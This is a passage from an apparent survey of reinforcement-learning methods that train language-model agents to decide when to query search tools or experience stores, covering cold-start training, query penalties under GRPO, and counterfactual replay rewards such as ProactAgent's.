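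Cai and colleagues conclude that an agent needs supervised examples before reinforcement learning can shape its use of retrieval. The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because the supervised stage also teaches the agent how to write ScienceWorld's ordinary actions. An agent that wastes rounds on invalid commands would also take longer and fail more often. Supervised training on the same trajectories with the queries removed would separate the two effects. The agent also did surprisingly well without the supervised stage. It scored 59.5%, compared with 2% for the untrained model and 52.0% for an agent that had supervised training and ordinary GRPO training but no experience store.

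MemHarness provides weaker evidence, since Wu and colleagues did not try reinforcement learning without the cold start. They did test the model right after the cold start with its memory switched off, and it completed 7.6% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 14.5% for the untrained model. Most of the loss came from the simplest type of task, picking up an object and putting it somewhere, where success fell from 33.4% to 11.8%, and from cleaning tasks, where it fell from 19.3% to zero. On WebShop, the same recipe raised success from 7.8% to 17.6%. The test may account for part of the ALFWorld loss, because the cold-start examples had taught the model to query a memory that was now switched off. After reinforcement learning, the full system reached 85.2% on ALFWorld despite the low score after the cold start.

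The remaining comparisons come from question answering with search tools. In *InfoAgent*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B to research hard questions on the web. For the cold start, the supervised training before reinforcement learning, they used 14,000 trajectories written by o3, a much stronger OpenAI model. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are difficult to find online, the agent with a cold start made 33.5 tool calls per question and answered 10.0% correctly, while an agent that went straight to reinforcement learning made 9.7 calls and answered 3.0% correctly. The second agent learned to search more as training went on, but it repeated queries more often, whereas the first learned to vary them.

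*Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for WebSailor, another web agent. WebSailor's developers compared direct reinforcement learning with reinforcement learning after a modest supervised cold start, and the version with the cold start converged to a much higher final performance. They attributed this to how rarely the agent is rewarded early in training, when it needs many tool calls before it can get anything right.

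*Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) reports a contrary result. Its agent, FactAgent, searches Wikipedia, writes the facts it finds into a store, and answers from them. The supervised stage, or cold start, used 600 trajectories produced by the untrained model and filtered for correct answers and valid format. The paper describes accuracy with and without this stage as comparable, and its detailed results show 49.5% of answers correct with the cold start and 51.2% without. The test sets contain more than 50,000 questions, so the difference is unlikely to come from the choice of questions, but it could easily come from variation between training runs.

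The cold start did make training more stable. Some runs without it collapsed partway through, after which the model produced garbled actions that the system could not execute. This never happened after a cold start. That stability could matter more than a point or two of accuracy to a team that can pay for only one run, though it is just a convenience if the team can restart a failed run.

Li and colleagues found that about half the systems in their survey, including Search-R1 and R1-Searcher, skip the supervised cold start. They say these teams skipped it for simplicity, so the count is weak evidence of what works best. Teams that kept the stage reported steadier early training and faster convergence.

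### Why the results disagree

The disagreement looks smaller once the untrained model's success rate is set beside each comparison.

| System and benchmark | Untrained | Reinforcement learning only | Cold start first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProactAgent, ScienceWorld | 2.0% | 59.5% | 70.5% | +11.0 |
| InfoAgent, BrowseComp | 1.0% | 3.0% | 10.0% | +7.0 |
| InfoAgent, BrowseComp-ZH (Chinese) | 10.4% | 15.8% | 18.7% | +2.9 |
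| InfoAgent, Xbench-DS (Chinese) | 20.0% | 33.3% | 35.3% | +2.0 |
| FactAgent, seven question sets | 34.9% | 51.2% | 49.5% | −1.7 |

The cold start helped most where the untrained model almost never succeeded, and did not help where it already succeeded about a third of the time. This is expected with GRPO, which learns little from a group of answers that are all wrong. FactAgent used groups of six, and at a success rate of 34.9%, up to 92% of groups contain at least one correct answer. But there are only five comparisons from three systems, and the systems differ in other ways that could produce the same pattern.

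FactAgent and InfoAgent are trained with different rewards. FactAgent receives partial credit for an answer that overlaps with the correct one, and further reward for each step that uncovers a useful fact, so it can learn from a failed attempt. InfoAgent receives 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

The format of the actions also matters. Search-R1's prompt explains in a few sentences that the model may write a search request between two tags, and a capable model can follow that without training. FactAgent has to write nested JSON, a strict data format in which one missing bracket makes an action invalid, and when it collapsed, it produced invalid JSON of this kind. *HaPRL* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that answer questions about large images by cropping and enlarging parts of them. Before training, none of its four models could reliably write the coordinates of a crop.

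The source of the examples may explain even more. FactAgent's 600 trajectories came from the model itself, so they could make its format more reliable but could hardly teach it a new strategy. InfoAgent's came from o3, a better researcher, and taught the smaller model to plan, backtrack and rephrase failed searches. Calling both a cold start hides this difference. InfoAgent's seven extra points on BrowseComp may come more from copying o3 than from doing supervised training before reinforcement learning.

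A query to an experience store is usually one tag and a line of free text, so a good prompt might be enough to teach the format. The harder problem is that success is rare in a task like ScienceWorld, and a supervised cold start helps with that mainly by making the agent better at the task. Once the agent sometimes succeeds, reinforcement learning can begin to favour its better-timed queries.

### How the examples shape later habits

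A cold start can set how often the agent queries even when the agent learns nothing from it about when to query. Zhang and colleagues split their o3 trajectories into those with fewer than ten tool calls and those with ten or more, and trained a model on each set without reinforcement learning.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, short examples | Accuracy, long examples | Calls, short | Calls, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
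| BrowseComp | 2.8% | 7.1% | 8.8 | 37.1 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 5.9% | 15.6% | 4.0 | 33.1 |
| WebWalkerQA (website navigation) | 36.2% | 47.2% | 5.6 | 24.1 |

The model trained on short examples stopped searching too early. The model trained on long examples was more accurate on all three benchmarks, but it ran out of context in 80% of cases on BrowseComp, compared with 5% for the short-example model. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend training mostly on long examples, with a small share of short ones.

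o3 needed fewer calls on easier questions, so the two sets differ in difficulty as well as length. They probably also differ in size. Training on easy questions could therefore have caused the early stopping, though the practical lesson for anyone assembling cold-start data is much the same.

*SynPlanResearch-R1* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) aims to teach research agents to search deliberately. The team had noticed that agents stopped after too few searches, and that they kept running new searches when they should have opened a page they had already found. Reinforcement learning fixed neither problem, because it can only reinforce the kinds of attempts the agent already makes.

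To fix this, they generated examples from random plans. For each question, a program drew a plan of three to eight tool calls. The first was always a search, and each later call was equally likely to be a search or a page visit. Qwen3-32B then had to answer the question while following the plan. With the plan only in the prompt, the model followed it just 28% of the time. So they also began each of the model's thoughts with a cue, such as a suggestion to examine one of the candidate pages, and the model completed the thought. This raised adherence to 77%. The model averaged 4.4 calls, up from 1.4 with neither plan nor cues. They made 16 attempts per question, kept those with a correct answer and valid format, and had Claude rewrite the thoughts so that the cues read naturally.

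After this cold start, Qwen3-8B was trained using GRPO, with a reward for correct, well-formatted answers. Its average score over seven benchmarks was 0.580, compared with 0.547 for the best rival method. Agents that began with ordinary examples, or with none, also increased their calls during training but stayed below this agent at every checkpoint. The agent that started from random plans earned less reward early on than the one that started from ordinary examples, but later overtook it, apparently because its attempts remained more varied and provided a wider range for GRPO training.

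As with MemHarness's random queries, the program draws each random plan without regard to what the question needs. The filter adds a little information, because a plan that is too short for a hard question usually leads to a wrong answer, and the filter removes it. But the filter does not remove plans that are too long. If the model answers an easy question correctly after eight calls, all eight stay in the training data as behaviour to copy.

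The results may show a trace of this. When Zeng and colleagues left out the cues, scores fell on two web benchmarks and on multi-hop questions, which need facts from several pages. But on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score rose from 0.475 to 0.511. A model can answer some of those questions by reasoning alone, so extra tool calls may have hurt its performance. But removing page visits lowered the GPQA score, so tools helped somewhat.

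Later training can reduce excess queries left by a cold start more easily than it can get an agent to discover searches it never tries. Li and colleagues describe FrugalRAG, a question-answering system that first learns to search widely through supervised training, then learns when to stop through reinforcement learning. This approach works only if the reward gives the agent a reason to stop, which a plain outcome reward does not.

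### Choosing a starting point

All of this makes it hard to judge a cold start before reinforcement learning has run. The supervised loss measures how well the model predicts the next token of the examples. During that training, the example supplies all the earlier tokens, so the model never has to continue from its own mistakes. Li and colleagues point out that this hides errors that compound once the agent acts by itself. With MemHarness's data, a model could lower its loss by predicting GPT-5.1's phrasing more exactly, without getting better at choosing when to query. It could also assign so much probability to the examples that its rollouts are all similar, which leaves GRPO little to compare.

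Performance straight after the cold start does not reliably predict performance after reinforcement learning. MemHarness's model got worse at ALFWorld before it became good at it, and FactAgent's score fell from 34.9% to 32.3% before reinforcement learning raised it to 49.5%. Such a loss can also last. In *HaPRL*, the cold start made cropping possible for visual agents but lowered their accuracy by 3.0 to 8.7 points, compared with the same models answering at once without tools. Reinforcement learning on final answers did not recover this loss for two of the four models. Qwen3-VL-4B ended at 34.0%, below the 40.1% it had scored before any training.

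Chen and colleagues then changed the reward so that, among attempts with correct answers, it favoured those that searched the image well, judged against a record of how a person had searched it. All four models finished 4.2 to 7.4 points above their untrained scores. In a further experiment, they used this reward only in an early stage, followed by ordinary training on final answers. The later training added 6.1 points, compared with 0.9 when the early stage had also rewarded only the final answer.

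## Rewards for the whole task and penalties for querying

Once an agent sometimes queries and sometimes succeeds, the simplest way to train it further is to reward only success and let it learn from that when to query. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) did this for question answering, without a cold start and with a search engine over Wikipedia as the external memory. The agent learned to search on practically every question, and later methods tried to correct this by penalizing each query. Researchers have tested these methods almost entirely on question answering and on mathematics with a Python interpreter, not on interactive tasks.

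Search-R1's prompt tells the model to reason first and to search if it finds it lacks knowledge. After each search request, the system pauses the model, fetches three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and adds them to the context. The model then continues until it writes an answer or reaches the limit on actions. The reward is 1 if the answer matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise.

Fetched passages become part of the rollout, so an unmodified objective would train the model on them as if it had written them. Jin and colleagues left those tokens out of the loss, which raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy over seven question sets from 34.3% to 43.1%. The same model scored 30.4% when given passages only once, at the start, and 27.6% after reinforcement learning without search. These training runs used PPO. GRPO learned faster, but its reward collapsed after many steps, and the same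 model reached only 35.0%.

Jin and colleagues noticed that the model searched more as training went on. In *AdaSearch*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) later tested the released 7B model and found that it searched on every question, including the 27.6% it could answer correctly without searching. In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that rollouts without a search had almost disappeared by step 50 of their own training run, and that by the end of the run about half the searches came after the agent already had enough evidence. On the test questions, they counted only 13 to 16% of searches as redundant for agents trained this way, so the figure of a half may overstate the problem.

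### What GRPO does with a small penalty

If an agent attempts a question four times, twice with a query and twice without, and answers correctly every time, an outcome reward gives every attempt an advantage of zero. On harder questions, where success often depends on a query, the same reward favours querying. The same weights handle both kinds of question, so the habit of querying probably spreads from the hard questions to the easy ones.

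The obvious remedy is to subtract a little for each query, say 0.1.

| Case | Rewards without a query | Rewards with a query | Advantages without a query | Advantages with a query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All right, no penalty | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| All right, penalty of 0.1 | 1, 1 | 0.9, 0.9 | +1, +1 | −1, −1 |
| One unaided attempt wrong, penalty of 0.1 | 1, 0 | 0.9, 0.9 | +0.74, −1.72 | +0.49, +0.49 |

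In the second case the rewards have a mean of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.05, so dividing by the standard deviation turns a difference of 0.1 into advantages of +1 and −1. A penalty of 0.001 would produce the same advantages. In the third case a single wrong answer raises the standard deviation to 0.41, and the two attempts with a query now have the higher average advantage, +0.49 compared with −0.49 for the two without.

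This can push the agent in the wrong direction. Take a question that it gets right 80% of the time alone and every time with a query. After the penalty, querying earns 0.9 and not querying earns 0.8 on average, so the agent should query. But if each group contains two attempts of each kind, both unaided attempts succeed 64% of the time, one fails 32% of the time and both fail 4% of the time. The average advantage of a query is then

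$$0.64 \times (-1) + 0.32 \times 0.49 + 0.04 \times 1 \approx -0.44$$

GRPO therefore discourages a query that raises the expected reward. With these groups, it starts to discourage querying once the agent can answer alone about 62% of the time, although querying gives the higher expected reward until that figure reaches 90%. The effect is weaker in larger groups because fewer of them are free of mistakes. With four attempts of each kind, the average is −0.22.

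Fang and Sun (2026), in *AdaTIR*, found the same fault in agents that solve mathematics problems with Python, and call it sign reversal. When every attempt is right, those with more calls than average get negative advantages, however small the difference in reward. Some push against extra calls is the purpose of a penalty, so the fault lies mainly in its size. Their remedy computes one advantage for correctness, $A_i^{\text{acc}}$, and another for economy, $A_i^{\text{eff}}$, and limits the second:

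$$A_i = A_i^{\text{acc}} + r_i\,\beta\,\text{clip}\big(A_i^{\text{eff}},\ -\delta|A_i^{\text{acc}}| - \eta,\ \delta|A_i^{\text{acc}}| + \eta\big)$$

Here $r_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a wrong answer gets no reward for querying less. When every attempt is right, $A_i^{\text{acc}}$ is zero and the push cannot exceed $\beta\eta$, which the designer can make small. Fang and Sun also drop the penalty on questions that the current policy answers correctly in at most a fifth of its attempts.

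Compared with ordinary GRPO, this cut Qwen2.5-7B's Python calls on GSM8K from 0.83 to 0.02 per question, while accuracy rose from 91.0% to 92.8%. On the 30 competition problems of AIME 2024, calls fell from 2.0 to 1.5 per question and accuracy rose from 33.8% to 37.1%, a gain of about one problem. But accuracy fell by 2.4 points on another competition set, AMC 2023.

A penalty can also remove the training signal. *CARE-PO* (2026) points out that an efficiency reward may make all the scores in a group equal, which leaves no differences for GRPO to learn from. With a penalty of 0.1 per query, for example, a right answer after ten queries scores no higher than a wrong answer.

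### Penalties on the number of calls

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently*, began with the idea that each question has a smallest number of calls with which a given model can answer it. They first tried adding a bonus for few calls to the reward for a right answer. The model learned to collect the bonus by calling less and answering wrongly. Their method, OTC, therefore multiplies the two, so a wrong answer earns nothing however few calls it used. In the GRPO version, the factor for a rollout with $m$ calls is

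$$r_{\text{tool}} = \begin{cases} \cos\left(\dfrac{m\pi}{2m + c}\right) & n = 0 \\[2ex] \sin\left(\dfrac{m\pi}{m + n}\right) & n > 0 \end{cases}$$

where $n$ is the fewest calls in any correct rollout for that question so far, and $c$ is the limit on calls, which was 4 for search. If the model has ever answered without searching, a right answer after one search earns 0.87, and after two searches 0.71. If the record is one search, a right answer after two earns 0.87.

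With PPO, OTC uses the cosine for every question because PPO samples only one rollout per question. This version cut a 7B model's searches from 3.3 to 1.0 per question on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, while accuracy fell only from 44.9% to 44.6%. On HotpotQA, where each question needs facts from two pages, searches fell from 3.7 to 1.5 and accuracy rose by 0.3 points. The 3B model's accuracy fell more on Natural Questions, from 40.3% to 35.5%.

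The averages suggest that some of these agents learned to search a fixed number of times, whatever the question. The 3B model trained with PPO averaged between 1.01 and 1.05 searches per question on all seven test sets, from simple trivia to MuSiQue, whose questions require several linked facts. It seems to have gone from always searching several times to always searching once. The 7B model trained with GRPO adjusted more to the question, averaging 0.43 searches on TriviaQA and 1.22 on MuSiQue.

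OTC's target also depends on luck. One correct guess without a search sets $n$ to zero, and every later search on that question then reduces the reward, even if the model would usually fail without searching. *CARE-PO* similarly objects that the target drifts with the policy because it comes from the policy's own samples.

The search agent IKEA, from Huang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Internal-External Knowledge Synergistic Reasoning for Efficient Adaptive Search Agent*, adds a small reward for searching when the answer is wrong. With $k$ searches out of at most $k_{\max}$, the reward is

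$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + 0.2\,(1 - k/k_{\max}) & \text{right answer} \\ 0.05 & \text{wrong answer, } k > 0 \\ 0 & \text{wrong answer, } k = 0 \end{cases}$$

and −1 if the rollout breaks the required format. A failed guess therefore earns slightly less than a failed search, which should encourage the agent to search when it doesn't know. Huang and colleagues also balanced the training questions, half of them easy for the untrained model and half hard. They reasoned that easy questions alone would teach the agent never to search, and that hard ones alone would teach it always to search.

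IKEA's 7B agent, trained from an instruction-tuned model, averaged 50.1% accuracy with 0.91 searches per question, compared with 45.0% and 1.85 for Search-R1. It searched more on the hard half of Natural Questions (0.89 times per question) than on the easy half (0.59). The other three IKEA agents hardly distinguished between the halves, making between 1.00 and 1.02 searches per question on both.

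Searching once on every question may be a sensible response to this reward. On the easy half of Natural Questions, a 7B base model trained without search answered 66.8% of questions correctly, while IKEA's agent, trained from the same base model, searched about once per question and answered 74.8% correctly. If the limit is two searches or more, the model without search would average a reward of about 0.80 per question under IKEA's scheme, and the agent would average at least 0.83. Huang and colleagues call a question easy if the untrained model gets it right even once in several tries, so searching still helps on many "easy" questions.

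AdaSearch tested the simplest penalty, which subtracts 0.05 per search from the reward for a right answer. Qwen2.5-3B then averaged 33.2% accuracy, compared with 38.1% for a model trained on the outcome alone. When the penalised model chose not to search, it was right only 36% of the time. On questions that nobody can answer from memory, it searched 43% of the time, compared with 97% for IKEA. Raising the penalty to 0.25 cut searches only from 0.77 to 0.67 per question and lowered accuracy by another 1.1 points. Such a small change in searching is expected under GRPO, because normalisation removes much of the difference between a small penalty and a large one.

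Tang and colleagues got worse results with their own fixed penalty. Searches fell sharply, and training collapsed around step 250. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) also warns that aggressive efficiency penalties can destabilize training and lower final performance.

Some teams reward extra searching instead. The survey of agentic search by Lin and colleagues lists ReZero, which rewards an agent for trying again after a search but gives less for each further retry, and Pangu DeepDiver, which rewards extra search calls. Such rewards suit an agent that searches too little, but not one that already searches too much.

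### AdaSearch: practise first, then decide

AdaSearch removes the price on queries altogether. It trains the model to answer questions and, separately, to judge whether it needs to search.

In the first stage, the model attempts each question ten times under a prompt to answer from its own knowledge and five times under a prompt that allows up to three searches. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each set of attempts forms its own GRPO group, so training never compares an attempt that searched with one that was not allowed to search.

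Next, the trained model answers each question several times without searching, and Lin and colleagues calculate the share it gets right. If the share is at least 0.5, they label the question "yes", meaning the model's own knowledge is enough. Otherwise they label it "no". Because the model has already been through the first stage, the labels reflect what it learned there.

In the second stage, the model reads a question, reasons about whether it knows the answer, and writes yes or no. It gets a reward of 1 if this matches the label. For a new question, the finished agent makes this decision first, then starts over with the prompt for that decision, without its earlier reasoning in the context.

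Lin and colleagues trained every method on 8,192 questions, half easy for the model and half hard. They also tried a decision bonus, which adds 0.5 to the reward when the agent searches on a question the untrained model usually got wrong, or doesn't search on one it usually got right. The table gives averages over seven test sets. The decision score runs from 0 to 100 and measures how well the agent identifies the questions it can answer without searching.

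| Method | Accuracy, Qwen2.5-3B | Decision score, Qwen2.5-3B | Searches per question, Qwen2.5-3B | Accuracy, Llama-3.2-3B | Decision score, Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 38.1% | 0.1 | 1.64 | 40.7% | 2.1 |
| Penalty of 0.05 per search | 33.2% | 47.3 | 0.77 | 36.2% | 53.4 |
| Decision bonus | 34.1% | 51.3 | 1.00 | 36.6% | 55.8 |
| IKEA | 35.3% | 47.7 | 0.88 | 37.5% | 57.0 |
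| AdaSearch | 36.0% | 54.0 | 1.08 | 39.0% | 60.6 |

AdaSearch made the best decisions with both models and lost the least accuracy relative to Search-R1. Its advantage over IKEA is less secure than it appears in the table. When Lin and colleagues let Qwen sample its answers, as deployed models often do, AdaSearch averaged 35.2% and IKEA 35.0%, although AdaSearch kept its lead in the decision score. IKEA also searched less. Relative to Search-R1, both agents lost roughly 3.7 points of accuracy for each search they saved per question, while the agent trained with the simple penalty lost 5.6. An operator who cares only about accuracy and search fees has little reason to prefer AdaSearch to IKEA on Qwen.

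AdaSearch's Qwen agent is still unreliable at judging when to search. When it decided not to search, its answer was right only 45% of the time, about the same as IKEA's. Searching would not have corrected all the wrong answers, since the agent that always searched also failed on most questions.

The labels reflect whether the model needs a search, not how much a search would help, so a question that the model solves 55% of the time gets "yes" even if a search would raise that to 95%. The first stage already produces success rates with and without search, so basing the labels on the difference would take little extra work. Changing the threshold only trades the number of searches against accuracy. With a threshold of 0.9 instead of 0.5, Qwen made 1.21 searches per question and reached 36.8% accuracy.

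### SAAS: a penalty that follows the boundary

SAAS, from Tang and colleagues, keeps the penalty for searching but applies it only where the current policy seems able to do without the search. During their training with outcome rewards, the share of questions that the model could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300. Some training methods raise this share on purpose. For example, R1-Searcher++, from Li and colleagues, rewrites retrieved facts as if the model had recalled them and trains the model on the result, so that it needs fewer searches later.

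For each question, SAAS samples eight rollouts from the current policy, four with search disabled and four with it enabled. It then classifies the question by the number of correct answers.

| Right answers with search disabled | Right answers with search enabled | Penalty for a right answer after $N$ searches |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | any number | $0.05\,N$ |
| 0 | 1 or more | $0.05\,\max(0, N - N_{\min})$ |
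| 1 | any number | none |
| 0 | 0 | none |

$N_{\min}$ is the smallest number of searches in any correct rollout from the second group. When the model needs to search, the penalty applies only to searches beyond that number. Wrong answers carry no penalty, and partly right answers earn credit for the words they share with the reference. SAAS calculates advantages separately within each group of four.

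Training begins with the answer reward alone, and the penalty for querying starts only when accuracy on held-out questions stops improving. In the run that Tang and colleagues plot, searches rose to about two per question, then fell below one after the penalty started, while answer quality dipped slightly and recovered.

| Model | GRPO, accuracy | GRPO, searches | SAAS, accuracy | SAAS, searches |
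|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46.5% | 2.26 | 45.8% | 1.13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.2% | 2.94 | 48.7% | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.6% | 2.21 | 52.8% | 1.25 |

SAAS cut searches by 43 to 67% and lost 0.7 to 1.5 points of accuracy. These losses are small, but they fall mostly on questions that require several facts, where searching matters. The 7B model lost 4.0 points on HotpotQA, 3.3 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 2.7 on MuSiQue, which all consist of such questions, while its accuracy hardly changed on the three sets of single-fact questions. This suggests that the agent now stops searching too early on some multi-fact questions. Qwen3-4B only partly fits this pattern, since it gained 3.1 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

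The SAAS agents also still searched on 46–61% of the questions they could have answered alone, compared with 100% for the agents trained on outcomes. The share of all searches that were redundant fell from 13–16% to 6–11%.

Delaying the penalty accounts for a good part of the result. When Tang and colleagues applied it from the start, the 3B model's score fell from 45.8% to 40.9%, and the model made 0.95 searches per question. *Act Wisely* (Yan, 2026) reports a similar benefit for Metis, an agent that uses tools to answer questions about images. Metis has separate training signals for accuracy and efficiency, so it learns to solve tasks before it learns to limit its tool calls. It ended up more accurate with far fewer calls.

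Estimating the boundary from the untrained model instead of the current one lowered SAAS's accuracy to 42.8%. Lin and colleagues suspect the same weakness in their decision bonus, which also used labels from before training. But AdaSearch, which makes its labels once, after the model has learned to answer, scored slightly higher than a version that made them during training. Labels may therefore not need constant updating, and may only need to be made late enough in training.

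SAAS still has the normalisation problem. If all four search-enabled rollouts are right and two of them searched once, the advantages are still +1 and −1. The sorting limits this to questions where the penalty seems justified, but it relies on only four attempts. If the model answers a question correctly without searching 30% of the time, it will get at least two of four attempts right about 35% of the time, and SAAS will then penalise every search on that question.

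### From single questions to long tasks

Several of these lessons should also apply to an agent with an experience store. The text its memory returns needs masking for the same reason Wikipedia passages do, and GRPO will exaggerate a small penalty in any group where every attempt succeeds. Delaying the penalty may matter even more in a long task, because an agent that rarely succeeds has had few chances to learn which queries help. But Wang and colleagues leave longer tasks to future work, and counting queries is a much poorer guide in those tasks.

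Suppose an agent finishes a household task twice. In the first episode it makes one query, which tells it where apples usually are. In the second it makes the same useful query and later a needless one. With a penalty of 0.1 per query, the rewards are 0.9 and 0.8, and the advantages are +1 and −1. Training therefore encourages the useful query in the first episode and discourages it in the second. This problem is rare when a question takes only one search, but an episode with 30 decisions may contain many queries, some useful and some needless, and their total number doesn't show which to drop.

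The number of queries is also a poor measure of efficiency when the agent takes other actions too. A query that saves the agent from opening ten cupboards shortens the episode, yet a penalty on queries alone favours opening the cupboards. Penalising every step would avoid this. Other actions also make records such as OTC's $n$ and SAAS's $N_{\min}$ less reliable. If one rollout happens to open the right cupboard first, it succeeds with no query, and OTC then counts every query in the other successful rollouts as excess.

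SAAS's comparison could use whole episodes, four with memory disabled and four with it enabled. That would show whether memory helps with the task, but not whether the agent should query at a particular step, such as step 12. Testing that requires separate continuations from step 12, with and without a query. AdaSearch decides only once, at the start, so it has the same limit as Adaptive-RAG's classifier.

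Search-R1, AdaSearch and SAAS all searched a fixed copy of Wikipedia, whereas an experience store starts out empty and fills up. Early on, a penalty will correctly train the agent to query less. If the agent stops querying completely, GRPO has no rollouts with queries to compare, and the agent may still not query long after the store has filled with useful advice.

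## Rewarding a query by replaying the episode without it

ProactAgent compares querying with acting within a single episode. When the agent queries its memory during training, the system can restore the episode to that step, forbid the query and let the agent continue. The agent gets a reward for the query if the original attempt did better than the replay, and a penalty if it did worse. Cai and colleagues report evidence only from interactive tasks.

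In one ScienceWorld example, a query returned the fact that aluminium foil conducts electricity, and the agent finished the task immediately. When it continued from the same point without the query, it got stuck in an invalid wiring procedure and failed.

### An experience store in five parts

ProactAgent's experience store holds five kinds of entry, and a fact like the one about foil belongs to the first.

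| Kind of entry | Content | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Facts about the environment, results from tools | Any single attempt |
| Episodes | Plans, constraints and reminders | Any single attempt |
| Success skills | Strategies worth repeating | Successful attempts |
| Failure skills | Rules for avoiding an error | Failed attempts |
| Comparative skills | Why one attempt went better than another | Pairs of attempts at the same task |

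After each episode, a separate model, Qwen3-32B, writes the new memory entries. Each entry has a description of when to use it, followed by the fact or advice. Skills must not name particular objects or benchmarks, so that the advice can carry over to other tasks. For comparative skills, the model gives priority to pairs of attempts that come from replays, because both attempts are identical up to a known step.

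A query returns five entries, one of each kind. Within a kind, the store ranks each entry $r$ against the query $q$ by

$$\text{score}(q, r) = \text{sim}\big(e(q), e(r)\big) + \lambda_p\, p(r)$$

The first term measures how similar the query is to the entry's description of when to use it. The second adds the entry's priority $p(r)$, which rises by one whenever the agent retrieves the entry in an attempt that succeeds.

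This priority has the same weakness as an outcome reward, since it rises with every success in which the entry appeared, even if the entry made no difference. The priority also has no upper limit, while the similarity cannot exceed 1. If $\lambda_p$ were 0.01, an entry retrieved in 50 successful attempts would gain 0.5, enough to rank above a much more relevant one. The replays would be better evidence of which entries help, but the priority doesn't use them.

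### From a replay to a reward

When an ordinary training rollout contains several queries, the system randomly picks one other than the first or last. It restarts the environment and repeats the recorded actions up to that step, then blocks the query so the agent must choose an environment action. The same policy then continues to the end of the episode. The original rollout $i$, with the query, is paired with the replay $j$, without it.

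The system then computes a margin:

$$\Delta_i = \big(R_i^{\text{env}} - R_j^{\text{env}}\big) + \lambda_T\, \frac{T_j - T_i}{\max(T_j, 1)}$$

Here $R^{\text{env}}$ is the total reward from the environment and $T$ is the number of steps. The first part compares the results, and the second favours the shorter attempt. The process reward keeps only the sign of the margin:

$$r_i^{\text{proc}} = \begin{cases} +0.5 & \Delta_i > 0 \\ -0.5 & \Delta_i < 0 \\ 0 & \Delta_i = 0 \text{, or no replay} \end{cases}$$

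Two smaller terms discourage waste:

$$r_i^{\text{eff}} = -0.5 \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{repeated query}] + \text{clip}\left(0.25\, \frac{\bar{T} - T_i}{\max(\bar{T}, 1)},\ -0.25,\ 0.25\right)$$

The first subtracts 0.5 from the agent's reward if it sends exactly the same query text twice in one rollout, though the agent can avoid this by rephrasing. The second is a step bonus, where $\bar{T}$ is the average length of successful attempts at the same goal. If that average is 15 steps, an attempt of 12 steps gains 0.05 and one of 30 steps loses 0.25. The formula doesn't check for success, so a quick failure also gets the bonus, although Cai and colleagues describe it as a bonus for short successful attempts.

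GRPO uses the sum $R_i^{\text{env}} + r_i^{\text{proc}} + r_i^{\text{eff}}$ as the reward for each rollout and normalises it within the group as usual. Unlike a penalty on the number of queries, this reward can penalise a needless query without penalising a useful one, even in a task the agent always solves.

The share of rollouts without retrieval falls over three phases. It is half in the first phase, calibration, which provides plenty of pairs, and a quarter in the second, transition. In the last, refinement, every rollout can query, so the agent trains as it will be used. With no rollouts left for comparison in that phase, the process reward presumably no longer applies, and only the task result, the repetition penalty and the step bonus still shape the agent's queries.

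### Saving a few steps and saving the task

Suppose success is worth 1, successful attempts take 15 steps on average and the agent must stop after 30. Cai and colleagues' list of settings gives no value for the step weight $\lambda_T$, so take 0.1 for illustration. If the agent succeeds in 12 steps with the query and in 18 without it, the margin is

$$\Delta = (1 - 1) + 0.1 \times \frac{18 - 12}{18} \approx 0.033$$

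and the query earns +0.5. If the replay had failed at the 30-step limit, the margin would have been 1.06, and the query would still have earned +0.5.

| With the query | Without it | Margin | Process reward | Difference in total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success in 12 steps | Success in 18 | 0.033 | +0.5 | +0.60 |
| Success in 12 steps | Failure after 30 | 1.06 | +0.5 | +1.80 |
| Success in 19 steps | Success in 18 | −0.006 | −0.5 | −0.52 |
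| Failure after 20 steps | Failure after 30 | 0.033 | +0.5 | +0.67 |

The last column adds the task result and the step bonus, so turning a failure into a success still counts for more than saving six steps. But the process reward also gives the full 0.5, half the value of a success, for saving a single step. The unknown $\lambda_T$ hardly matters here because any positive value gives the same sign when both attempts get the same result.

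In the third row, the query was harmless but unnecessary and used up a step, so the agent learns to drop it, as intended. An outcome reward alone would have given the original episode and the replay without the query the same score.

In the fourth row, the agent earns a reward for failing sooner. Successful rollouts in the same group would still score higher, which limits the harm, but the pair gives little evidence in favour of the query. *CoBRA* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares answers with and without a search, and when both are wrong it leaves the question out of the supervised examples that teach the model when to search.

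A graded reward would keep the difference between the first two rows. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *CIPO*, train agents to choose between a single tool and a "skill" that runs several tools in sequence. They replay each rollout from one such choice, using the alternative, and calculate

$$r_{\text{cf}} = \text{clip}(\alpha \Delta,\ -\epsilon,\ \epsilon)$$

where $\Delta$ is the replay's reward minus the original's. The replay gains $r_{\text{cf}}$ and the original loses it. With $\alpha$ and $\epsilon$ both at 0.5, a difference of 0.033 would change each reward by 0.017, while a difference of 1.06 would change it by the full 0.5. Across three benchmarks and two models, agents trained this way completed 36.5% of tasks, compared with 29.3% for GRPO with skills but no replays. Li and colleagues did not test their graded reward against one that uses only the sign, so this doesn't show which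 is better.

### How often one pair misleads

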